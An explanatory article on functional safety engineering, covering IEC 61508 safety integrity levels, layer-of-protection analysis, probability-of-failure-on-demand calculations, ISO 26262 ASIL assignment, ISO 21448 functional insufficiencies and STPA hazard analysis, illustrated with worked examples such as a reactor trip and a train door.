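# Functional safety requirements and their extension to human factors and machine-learning components

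## What is a functional safety requirement?

A functional safety requirement specifies what a system must do to control a hazard and how reliably it must do so. Engineers write these requirements wherever safety depends on equipment reacting correctly to events, as in chemical plants, machinery, cars, railways and aircraft. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and committees for several industries have adapted it to their equipment. According to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the 2010 edition was still current in mid-November 2026, when voting closed on the first part of its successor.

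The IEC's introductory guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, a switch called an interlock cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, so the blade stops before a hand can reach it.

Most of the standard's vocabulary applies to this machine. Fowler (2022) reproduces the official definitions in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*. Harm is injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment; here it could be anything from a bruise to an amputation. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the spinning blade. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the risk is higher if the operator cleans the blade several times a day than once a month. Tolerable risk is the risk people accept in a particular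 context, given their society's current values. Safety is freedom from risk above that level, so a safe machine can still carry some risk.

This machine's safe state is a stationary blade. Stopping the blade when the cover rises is a safety function, which is an action a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state when a given hazard threatens.

### What the function must do, and how reliably

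"Stop the blade when someone opens the cover" is too vague to design from. In the IEC's example, a hazard analysis shows that the brake must act before the cover has opened more than 5 mm, and further analysis shows that the blade must stop within one second. These figures define what the safety function must do. A separate risk assessment, based on how badly the operator could be hurt and how often the cover is opened, determines the safety integrity, meaning how likely the function must be to work when needed. The complete requirement is roughly that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the system shall cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second, at safety integrity level (SIL) 2, the second lowest of four levels.

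*Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) gives a process-plant requirement of the same form. When the pressure in a pressure vessel reaches 2.6 bar, a valve must open within 2 seconds to prevent a rupture, again at SIL 2.

The numbers in a requirement determine what counts as a failure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If it takes 20, it has failed, even though it closed. Operating conditions also affect what counts as a failure. The requirement on the blade covers the whole chain from switch to brake in a particular environment, and a brake that stops the blade in time in a dry workshop might not do so in a wet one.

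Reliability cannot make up for a function that does too little. Fowler argues this with a simple sum. Suppose first that a safety function never fails. It still removes only part of the risk, because some situations lie outside what it can handle, and the size of that part depends entirely on what the function does and how well. Failures then eat into it:

*actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − reduction lost when the function fails to act − new risk created when the function acts wrongly*

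The last term covers a function that operates at the wrong moment or in the wrong way, such as a brake that seizes while the machine is running normally and throws a part loose. The equation is Fowler's reconstruction and does not appear in IEC 61508, but it follows from the standard's definitions. It matters in practice because Fowler, in earlier work on railways and air traffic management, found assessment methods that concentrated on how often safety systems failed and gave too little attention to how much risk those systems would remove if they worked perfectly.

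Many safety measures have no function to perform. A thick wall around a dangerous process protects people without detecting or responding to anything. The IEC's guide gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A temperature sensor in the windings that cuts the power is functional safety, while insulation that withstands the heat is not, although both address the same hazard. A household microwave oven has both kinds of protection. Its metal interior reflects the microwaves and keeps them inside. According to *Microwave Ovens*, a consumer page from the US Food and Drug Administration, US rules also require two independent interlocks that stop the microwaves when the door opens, plus a monitor that shuts the oven down if the interlocks fail. The IEC's guide treats functional safety as one way of dealing with a hazard, and gives priority to removing the hazard through design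 where possible.

### Random and systematic failures

A safety function can fail because a part breaks or because somebody made a mistake, and IEC 61508 separates these causes. A random failure comes from wear or other physical degradation of hardware. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the standard's definitions and sums this one up as "your kit breaks". Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of relays is steady enough for engineers to estimate.

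A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, such as an error in the specification, design, software or operating procedure. It recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Repairing the part or replacing it with an identical one usually does not help, so the underlying error has to be corrected.

The Boeing 787 provided a clear example, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described in an airworthiness directive in the Federal Register (2015). The aircraft has four main generator control units, and each contained a software counter that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, sending the unit into a "failsafe" mode. If all four had been switched on at the same time, they would shut down together, in any phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. Having four units protects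 against one of them breaking, but not against this fault, because all four had the same software error. The "failsafe" mode is safe for a single generator but dangerous for the aircraft when every generator enters it together.

The FAA first ordered operators to power the aircraft down at least every 120 days. That kept the counter from reaching its limit but left the fault in place. A later directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, required new software.

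Random failures have measurable rates, so engineers combine the failure rates of the switch, the circuit and the brake into a figure for the whole safety function, and add redundancy or test more often if the figure is too high. Software has no comparable rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that developers instead apply increasingly rigorous techniques as the required SIL rises. ISO 26262, the car industry's specialised version of IEC 61508, lists such techniques. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 software methods in it, including coding rules, design reviews and several types of test. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

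Salay and Czarnecki state the underlying principle that enough rigour in development will reduce the risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This is a working assumption, and it provides weaker support than a measured failure rate. A software team working to SIL 3 has a numerical target for the safety function, but most of its evidence is that it followed the practices the standard prescribes for SIL 3.

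According to the IEC's 2022 overview, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, and the growing importance of systematic failures in complex systems led to the idea of the SIL. The overview also cites a study of 34 control-system incidents by the UK's Health and Safety Executive. The study attributed the primary cause to the specification in 44% of cases, to design and implementation in 15%, and to installation and commissioning in 6%. About two thirds of the failures were therefore present before the system entered service, and better hardware would not have corrected the faulty specifications. However, the sample is small, and a study of incidents cannot show how often well-specified systems fail.

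Calculated figures deserve some caution for the same reason. Lundteigen and Rausand note that manufacturers' failure rates mostly cover random failures during a component's useful life. Users also see wear-out and systematic failures, and often experience higher failure rates than the manufacturers suggest.

### The four safety integrity levels

A SIL is a band of required safety integrity, which analysts choose by comparing the risk without the safety function to the tolerable risk. The measure of integrity depends on how often the function has to act. An emergency shutdown valve may sit idle for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden until a test or an emergency. Engineers therefore use the probability that the valve will not work when needed, averaged over time, which they call the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If a function is in frequent or continuous use, a dangerous failure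 will meet a demand almost at once, so the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead. The boundary between rare and frequent use is one demand a year.

| SIL | Rare use: average PFD | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

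Only dangerous failures count here, meaning those that keep the function from acting when it should. If the interlock stops the blade unnecessarily, the failure is not counted, because it interrupts production but injures nobody.

When a safety function is rarely needed, its PFD directly determines how much it reduces risk. Suppose that without protection an accident would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function that fails on one demand in 80 would lengthen that interval to about 800 years. Its PFD is 1/80, or 0.0125, which falls in SIL 1. Under the pressure-vessel requirement above, risk must fall by a factor of 150, so the PFD can be at most about 0.0067, which falls in SIL 2.

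If the operator lifts the blade's cover every day, the hourly figures apply. SIL 2 then allows one dangerous failure in one million to ten million hours, or roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running, which is too long to test on a single machine.

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to brake or valve. Suppliers advertise "SIL 2" sensors and controllers, but the label means only that the part can support functions up to that level. A function that combines a SIL 2 sensor with a poor brake does not meet SIL 2.

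### From hazard analysis to operation

IEC 61508 organises the work as a lifecycle that runs from concept to decommissioning. Fowler works through the early phases using the example of a busy road that pedestrians need to cross.

The team first describes the source of danger, here the flow of traffic, and its surroundings: the width of the road, the weather, a nearby school, the people who cross and their willingness to take chances. It then sets the scope of the analysis, which might exclude collisions between vehicles, for example. Next, it carries out the hazard and risk analysis. The main hazard is that moving traffic and pedestrians are about to occupy the same stretch of road at the same time.

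The team uses this hazard to write an overall requirement to keep pedestrians and moving traffic apart in time or in space. The wording deliberately leaves the solution open, so a footbridge would satisfy it by passive means. If the team chooses signals instead, it must specify a safety function with much more detailed requirements. These set how long a pedestrian waits after pressing the button, how long traffic must stand still, how much warning people get before the crossing period ends, and how the signals reach someone who cannot see or hear well. The "go" signals for pedestrians and vehicles must never be on together. The team also limits how often the signals may fail dangerously.

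Engineers then design and build the hardware and software, install the system, and confirm that it meets the safety requirements before it enters service. Operators test and maintain it for as long as it runs. After a modification, the team returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects. This precaution is necessary because changes after commissioning caused 20% of the incidents in the Health and Safety Executive's study.

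### The chain from requirement to check

Each step in the crossing example refines the one before. The rule about the two "go" signals comes from the requirement to keep people and traffic apart, which comes from the hazard. A circuit or a few lines of code will then implement the rule. The method assumes that engineers can keep refining a requirement until they have a design, and can check each step against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki find this assumption in ISO 26262, which assumes that a component's safety requirements are completely specified, and they note that aerospace practice does too.

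The assumption holds for the blade. The condition "5 mm or more" accounts for every position the cover could take, including those nobody will test. An engineer can examine the switch, the wiring and the brake and work out whether the blade will stop.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether engineers built the system according to its specification, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system for its safety purpose. Suppose the specification for the crossing gives pedestrians eight seconds, and the signals do too. The system passes verification, but it fails validation if many of the people who live nearby need fourteen seconds, because the requirement itself is wrong.

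The results go into a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the form that Salay and Czarnecki describe, it lists the hazards and the safety goals that address them, shows how each goal is successively refined, and presents the verification and test results. It must also include an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. A reader should be able to trace a piece of software back to the hazard that made it necessary.

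A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. To make one that detects pedestrians, developers collect many images labelled with the pedestrians' locations, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the component's internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the labels. The developers design how the component learns, but Khlaaf points out that this design does not determine what it will learn.

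## How is a functional safety requirement derived and shown to be met?

Engineers derive a safety requirement from the risk that remains after accounting for every other protection. The example here is a chemical reactor, with illustrative numbers. The reaction gives off heat, so if the cooling fails or the feed control valve sticks open, the pressure can rise until the vessel ruptures. A mechanical relief valve opens at high pressure and vents the contents to a safe place. The owner also plans an automatic trip, a safety function that will stop the feed before the pressure gets that high.

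### From an accident frequency to a SIL

Deriving a functional safety requirement starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which people who design, operate and maintain the plant go through it section by section and ask what would follow from deviations such as too little flow or too much pressure. Suppose the team finds two causes of overpressure, loss of cooling and a stuck valve, and expects each about once in 10 years, for a total of about 0.2 overpressures a year.

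The team then carries out a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes it as a table with one row for each cause. In each row, the team multiplies the frequency of the cause by each protection layer's probability of failure. It then adds up the rows and compares the total to the frequency it can tolerate.

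The relief valve fails on 1 demand in 100, so each row comes to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 ruptures a year. The total is 0.002, or one rupture every 500 years. The owner will tolerate one in 100,000 years, and the trip has to make up the difference:

*highest acceptable PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without the trip = 0.00001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.005*

The trip may fail on at most one demand in 200, which falls in SIL 2. PFD is the right measure because the trip has to act much less than once a year.

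Authorities, companies or society at large set the tolerable frequency, rather than deriving it from the calculation. Lundteigen describes one criterion under which certain safety barriers may be lost no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit is typically ten times stricter for any single event that could cause the loss, and the reactor's target is a single-event limit of this kind.

The estimate of how often the relief valve fails can change the SIL required of the trip by a whole level. *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a handbook chapter from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives a screening value of 1 failure in 100 demands, assuming the valve is well designed and regularly maintained. It also reports published values from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. If the reactor's contents tended to clog the valve and it failed on 1 demand in 10, the trip would need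 a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. If the valve failed on only 1 demand in 1,000, the trip could have a PFD of 0.05, which is SIL 1.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the trip shared a pressure sensor with the ordinary control system, one faulty sensor could both cause the overpressure and disable the trip. Lundteigen therefore allows the control system to count for at most a tenfold reduction in frequency, and for no reduction if its own failure started the event. An operator who responds to an alarm can also count as a layer, under separate conditions.

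Teams tend to choose cautious values to avoid optimism, and multiplying those values together compounds the caution. Beedle, in a conference paper for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, argues that LOPA often indicates a large gap in protection, or a high SIL, when the real gap may be small or absent. The owner can then spend a lot of money for little or no reduction in risk.

### Writing out the requirement

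A PFD of 0.005 covers only the reliability half of the requirement. The other half comes from the chemistry and the vessel. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 8 bar, the relief valve opens at 12 bar, and in the worst case the pressure climbs by 0.1 bar a second. A trip set at 10 bar then has 20 seconds before the relief valve opens. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, requires the trip to bring the plant to its safe state within the "process safety time", which is roughly how long the hazard takes to develop if nothing intervenes. The consultancy Kenexis (2025) quotes the clause and reports that the standard's committee was still debating the term in late 2024. The team allows the trip 10 seconds, since the pressure will keep rising for a while after the feed stops. The requirement now reads:

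> When the reactor pressure reaches 10 bar, the trip shall close the feed shut-off valve within 10 seconds and keep it closed until an operator resets it. The safe state is a reactor with no feed and a pressure below 12 bar. The average probability of failure on demand shall not exceed 0.005 (SIL 2).

The shut-off valve has to be separate from the control valve that might stick. The requirement specifies the PFD as well as the SIL, because "SIL 2" alone would allow a trip that fails twice as often as the reactor can tolerate.

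A full specification under IEC 61511 has many more entries. It must state how often technicians will test the trip, how they may bypass it during maintenance and how they will restore it, how many false trips the plant can accept, and what temperatures and contaminants the equipment will meet. It must define success for the valve, including how much it may leak when closed. It must also state whether the trip acts when it gains or loses power. In many designs, power holds the valve open against a spring, so a power cut closes it.

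### Checking the hardware

The trip consists of a pressure transmitter, a controller and the shut-off valve, and it fails if any of them fails, so engineers can add their failure rates. If the transmitter contributes 0.3 failures per million hours, the controller 0.1 and the valve 0.6, the total is one failure per million hours.

These rates count only dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the trip. Electronics can detect many of their own faults, and a repair crew can fix those within hours, so detected faults add little to the PFD. In one comparison by Lundteigen (2026) in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, detected failures were ten times as common as hidden ones and took 8 hours to repair, but raised the PFD only from 0.00438 to 0.00447.

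A hidden fault can appear at any time between tests. Just after a test the trip works. The probability that it has failed then grows almost in proportion to time, until the next test finds the fault and the crew repairs it. Over the whole interval the average is half the final value:

*PFD ≈ hidden dangerous failure rate × test interval ÷ 2*

A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly testing gives 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044, and the trip meets the target of 0.005. Testing every two years gives 0.0088, which is still inside the SIL 2 band but misses the target, and the expected rupture frequency rises to about one in 57,000 years. The longest interval that meets the target is 10,000 hours, or a little under 14 months.

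The result is also sensitive to the valve's failure rate. In a worked example, Lundteigen uses a rate of three hidden failures per million hours for a shutdown valve. At that rate, a single valve tested yearly would fail on 1.3% of demands, even if the transmitter and controller never failed.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. A real test may miss some, for example when technicians can close one valve at a time but cannot test a shutdown of the whole plant, in which many valves draw on the same hydraulic supply. Lundteigen gives 85% to 95% as an example of the share a test might reveal. If the reactor's yearly test reveals 90% of hidden faults, and the rest stay hidden until the owner replaces the equipment after 10 years, the PFD is about 0.0083, nearly as high as with a perfect test every two years.

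#### Adding a second channel

The owner could install a second complete channel, with its own transmitter, controller and valve, so that either one can stop the feed. If the channels failed independently, the trip would fail only when both happened to have hidden faults at once:

*PFD ≈ (hidden dangerous failure rate × test interval)² ÷ 3*

The divisor is 3, not the 4 obtained by squaring the single-channel figure, because both channels are most likely to be in a failed state together shortly before the test. With yearly testing, the result is 0.000026, about 170 times lower than for one channel.

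Real channels are not independent. Both transmitters may sit on the same blocked pipe, or the same technician may calibrate both of them wrongly. Engineers usually handle this with a beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause affecting all the channels together. Those failures behave like failures of a single channel, so they go back into the first formula. With a beta factor of 5%, the independent part comes to 0.000023 and the shared part to 0.000219, for a total of about 0.00024. The second channel still improves the trip by a factor of 18, but nine tenths of the remaining failures come from shared causes. Lundteigen's figures show how little a third channel would then add:

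| Channels, any one of which can stop the feed | PFD if all failures are independent | PFD with 5% common-cause failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.000026 | 0.00024 |
| 3 | 0.00000017 | 0.00022 |

The table slightly understates the benefit of the third channel, because some shared causes disable two channels and leave the third working. Lundteigen describes a refinement that halves the common-cause part for three channels. Even so, the owner would do better to separate the channels or use different types of sensor.

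Shared failures are rare, so there is little data on them, and engineers often estimate the beta factor from a checklist. Lundteigen adapts one from a machinery standard. It awards points for separate cables, sensors that work on different physical principles, and designers who understand common causes, among other things. A total of 35 or less gives a beta factor of 10%, and a total above 85 gives 1%. The checklist answers can therefore change the largest term in the calculation by a factor of ten.

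#### Limits on trusting the calculation

IEC 61508 requires a minimum amount of redundancy as well as a low enough PFD. Lundteigen describes the redundancy requirement as a brake on the use of optimistic failure rates. Under the usual route, the minimum depends on the SIL, how well engineers understand the ways the device can fail, and the proportion of its failures that are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics. In Lundteigen's SIL 2 example, this proportion is 85% for a pressure transmitter with complex electronics. A single transmitter would need 90%, so the design must have two. The reactor's single channel could pass the PFD calculation and still need a second transmitter.

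Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, caution that a calculated PFD is not the true value, but recommend it for comparing designs and tracking a system's performance over time. Plant owners track performance by recording the faults that tests reveal and recalculating the PFD with their own failure rates. If the reactor's trip failed twice as often as the designers assumed, testing it every six months would bring its PFD back to 0.0044.

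### Why software gets no such calculation

The figure of 0.0044 does not include mistakes in the controller's program. Such a mistake is a systematic failure, and engineers have no measured rate for it that they could add to the valve's. Yearly testing does not help in the way it does for a valve, because it leaves the program's mistakes in place unless it happens to trigger one.

Engineers control these mistakes by writing and checking the program in stages. Lundteigen follows a requirement much like the reactor's through them. The software specification requires the software to trip the reactor within 500 milliseconds on high pressure. The architecture then assigns the pressure reading to a safety input module and the logic to a particular controller. The detailed design identifies the transmitter, PT-101, and the exact rack, card and channel where its signal arrives, and does the same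 for the valve. Reviewers compare each stage with the one before. Testing runs in the opposite direction, from single modules to groups of modules to the whole system, and ends with validation against the original specification.

The SIL determines which techniques the team should use. At every level, IEC 61508 highly recommends a strongly typed programming language, which lets development tools catch errors such as text where a number belongs. It highly recommends systematic checking of error-prone parts of the language only at SIL 3 and 4. A team may leave out a highly recommended technique if it explains why. Manufacturers turn these recommendations into rules for their customers. The safety manual for one ABB controller permits a flowchart-like language called sequential function chart up to SIL 2, so the reactor's engineers could use it, but they would need another language if the trip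 moved up to SIL 3.

Before the plant starts up, independent assessors sample the documents, interview the engineers and check that the team followed its planned process. These checks can't show by calculation that the software fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100. The standard's practices are intended to be strict enough to make software failures negligible compared with hardware failures, and engineers who follow them then leave software out of the calculated failure probability. The link between a SIL's techniques and its failure band is a convention, and critics dispute it.

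Some engineers do include a number for systematic failures. Hauge and colleagues' method, which is widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, has terms for these failures, including those from software and human error. This makes the total more realistic, though a rate from past systems is weak evidence of the particular mistakes in a new program. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 keeps the technique-based approach. Its scope, as given on the British standards body BSI's consultation page, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, calls for measures "graded against the required systematic capability", meaning the level of confidence that the software must support.

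### How carmakers assign an ASIL

Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 determine an integrity level by assuming that a malfunction has happened and considering what it would do in different driving situations. They don't estimate how often the hazard will arise. The trade site 42how summarises the three ratings they use. Severity is how badly the event could injure people in or around the car. Exposure is how likely the situation is in everyday driving. Controllability is how likely the driver or somebody else is to avoid the harm.

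For example, a fault could apply the brakes hard when nobody has asked for braking, and lock the wheels. On a motorway the car may spin into other traffic and kill people, so severity is 3, the highest rating. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is 4, also the highest. Few drivers could recover, so controllability is 3, the rating for situations that are difficult or impossible to control.

ISO 26262 gives the result in a table, which follows the sum of the three ratings. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The motorway case adds up to 10 and so requires ASIL D. The same fault at walking pace in a car park might rate 1 for severity, 4 for exposure and 1 for controllability, a total of 6, and would need no ASIL. The team rates each situation separately and applies the highest result to the safety goal, which here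 is that the car shall not brake hard without a request.

Each one-step change in a rating moves the ASIL by one letter. If the team judged that at least 90% of drivers could control the motorway case, the controllability rating would drop to 2 and the safety goal to ASIL C. The judgement about drivers therefore affects the result as much as the relief valve figure did for the reactor.

Like a SIL, the ASIL then sets a target failure rate for the hardware and specifies development methods for the software. For ASIL D, the recommended target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

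#### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

Developing a whole braking system to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which a team splits a requirement between two parts that can each satisfy it alone. In the braking example, the main controller must not command hard braking without a request. If it does, a second controller with its own pedal sensor cuts power to the brake actuators, so the car brakes wrongly only if both controllers fail.

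If A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. ASIL D can become B and B, or C and A. It can also become D and ordinary quality management, which lets a team assign the full ASIL D requirement to a simple monitor and develop a complicated controller less strictly. Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in B(D), because they must still integrate and test the combined parts to that level. The hardware target for the complete function does not change.

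Decomposition resembles the reactor's second channel, except that the team adds levels of rigour where the reactor's engineers multiplied probabilities. No calculation shows that two ASIL B developments equal one ASIL D development. The rule also depends on the two parts being independent, and ISO 26262 requires the team to look for anything that could make both fail together, such as a shared power supply, sensor or piece of code. Two controllers running identical software would share its faults, as the Boeing 787's four generator control units did.

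The first large-scale production cars with brakes driven by electric motors instead of hydraulic pressure will use them only on the rear axle, with hydraulic brakes at the front. Schrade, in a German dissertation on such brakes, notes that having this second, different system greatly reduces the safety requirements on the electric part. Without the hydraulic brakes, Schrade concludes, the electric system must guarantee at least gentle braking to ASIL D.

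## Why are functional safety requirements the default, and what do they leave out?

Functional safety requirements became the default because they let engineers set risk-based targets for systems that contain software. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, traces the safety integrity level (SIL) to two changes over the preceding two decades. Engineers had begun to rate systems on a scale of risk rather than as simply safe or unsafe, and they had begun to rely on software, which has no failure rate to add to the hardware's. A SIL addresses both changes by turning a risk into a required degree of rigour.

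Defenders also point to practical advantages. The reactor's trip requirement traces back to a rupture, so an engineer who wants to relax it ten years later can find out what it protects against. Its figures of 10 bar and 10 seconds give a tester a clear pass/fail criterion. The owner can buy the transmitter, controller and valve from different suppliers and give each one a failure rate to meet, without explaining the plant's chemistry to them. Assessors can judge any plant by the same measures. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the PFD and the hourly failure rate in its guidance, *Control systems*, though it warns that a high-integrity system does not remove the need to work through the other ways of reducing risk.

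Each industry can also build on the general standard instead of starting from scratch. The National Academies distinguish "horizontal" standards such as IEC 61508, which cover a technology wherever it is used, from "vertical" standards for a single field. Railways, process plants and cars each have their own standards. Machinery has IEC 62061, whose committee accepted an HSE-funded method for choosing SILs, according to HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)*. Fowler argues that the "equipment under control" in IEC 61508 could even be the flow of traffic along a road or of aircraft through airspace. Aviation has a parallel tradition, in which engineers also use the guide ARP 4761 to derive equipment requirements from the hazards of each aircraft function.

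### What 34 incidents can show

All of these advantages depend on the requirement being right, and HSE's study of 34 control-system incidents suggests that it often isn't. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the full breakdown of primary causes, which corresponds to these numbers of incidents:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
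| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The study shows that bad specifications cause real accidents in more than a few odd cases, but it cannot show how common they are. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses the incidents as case studies to raise awareness, so they may have been chosen because they were instructive. Even if HSE had chosen them at random, the true share of specification failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The analysis also dates from 1995, and HSE left it unchanged in the 2003 edition because it judged that the findings still held despite large advances in technology. After an accident, it is easy to describe almost any surprise as something the specification should have mentioned.

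Other writers have drawn broader conclusions from the figures than 34 selected incidents can support. FMLink concludes that about three fifths of "all control system failures" are built in before operation begins. IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design* says that 59% of the root causes of a future dangerous fault are already present when plant owners first switch on.

Defenders can cite the result as a reason to write specifications more carefully, but critics can reply that the usual hazard analysis methods focus mainly on things that break, and so do little to help find what a specification has left out.

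### Harm when nothing has failed

An automated car can injure someone while every part of it works as designed. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, give the example of a car driving past a row of parked vehicles on a city street. The car stays in its lane at a speed that would be fine on an empty road, but when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vehicles, it cannot stop in time. Its brakes, sensors and computer all work, but its designers never specified that parked vehicles can hide people.

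This is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. The missing rule about hidden areas is a shortfall in specification. A camera system trained on images to recognise pedestrians has a shortfall in performance if it misses one in fog. ISO 26262 covers neither, because it deals with faults. For these, carmakers use a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and processing to understand the car's surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation. It also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks.

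Under ISO 21448, the team looks for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Here the triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area. As a remedy, Nolte and colleagues describe adding hidden areas to the car's model of the world and requiring the car to respond to people who might be in them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, it needs 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian could appear 10 metres ahead, the car must be travelling at about 33 km/h or less to stop in time. The team could therefore require the car to go no faster than 33 km/h whenever a parked vehicle 10 metres ahead could hide a person.

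Adding equipment would not have the same effect. The software company itemis points out that a second camera of the same type has the same weakness as the first. The second camera is a backup if the first breaks, but it can't see through a parked van either.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. The hidden pedestrian begins as unknown and unsafe. When an engineer thinks of it, or a test driver meets it, it becomes known and unsafe. The team changes the design, tests it, and moves the scenario into the known and safe group. The fourth group, unknown and safe, contains situations that nobody has considered but that the car would handle. The aim is to shrink both unsafe groups.

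Defenders of functional safety can answer that the problem is old. A pressure valve that opens on every demand but is too small to relieve the pressure is also insufficient, and IEC 61508 requires engineers to specify what the valve must achieve. Fowler's equation also allows for this, because it starts from the risk reduction of a function that never fails. Fowler also suggests that the target PFD could cover both cases where the function fails to operate and cases where it operates but does not help. ISO says that ISO 21448 is not meant for airbags or stability control, since engineers already have trusted ways to design and test them.

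This is a good answer for known scenarios, but it does little for unknown ones, because nobody can write a requirement for a situation nobody has thought of. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a carmaker must instead show that the car is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe scenarios. That claim covers the whole car and the roads it uses, and it doesn't trace back to a particular hazard as the reactor's trip does.

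### Accidents from inadequate control

Thrust reversers slow an airliner after landing, and an interlock stops pilots from using them in the air. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Tupolev's landing in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate and the interlock kept the reversers locked. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This instead drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed in this accident.

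Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to explain such cases. It treats safety as a problem of control. Pilots, software, managers and regulators all act as controllers. They issue commands, receive feedback, and choose the next command using a process model, which represents the current state of what they control. An accident occurs when these controllers fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen because a part breaks or because a process model is wrong. In Moscow, the interlock's process model wrongly indicated that the aircraft was in the air, and the pilots wrongly believed that the reversers were open.

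#### STPA on a train door

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on this model. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) demonstrates it on an automatic train door.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, which are people falling out of the train, being hit by a door, or being trapped in an emergency. From these they derive three hazards: the doors close on someone, the doors open away from a platform or while the train is moving, and people cannot get out in an emergency.

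The next step is to draw the control loop. The door controller sends "open" and "close" commands to a motor, which moves the door. Sensors report the door's position and whether anything is in the way. The controller also receives signals that show whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency.

Next, they take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The answer depends on the situation, so Thomas lists the combinations. For the "open" command, they come down to five:

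| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Yes | No, if people can move to another carriage |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | Only if someone is in the doorway |

The analysts turn each hazardous entry into a requirement by inverting it. The first row becomes "the door controller must not provide the open command while the train is moving", and the third becomes a requirement that the controller open the doors when the train has stopped in an emergency.

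The table can also reveal conflicts. If giving a command and withholding it would both be hazardous in the same situation, no controller can satisfy the requirements. A program can flag these conflicts automatically. For example, if a fire broke out on a moving train and passengers had no other way out of the carriage, opening the doors or keeping them closed would be hazardous. A connecting door between carriages would resolve the conflict, which no change to the door controller could do.

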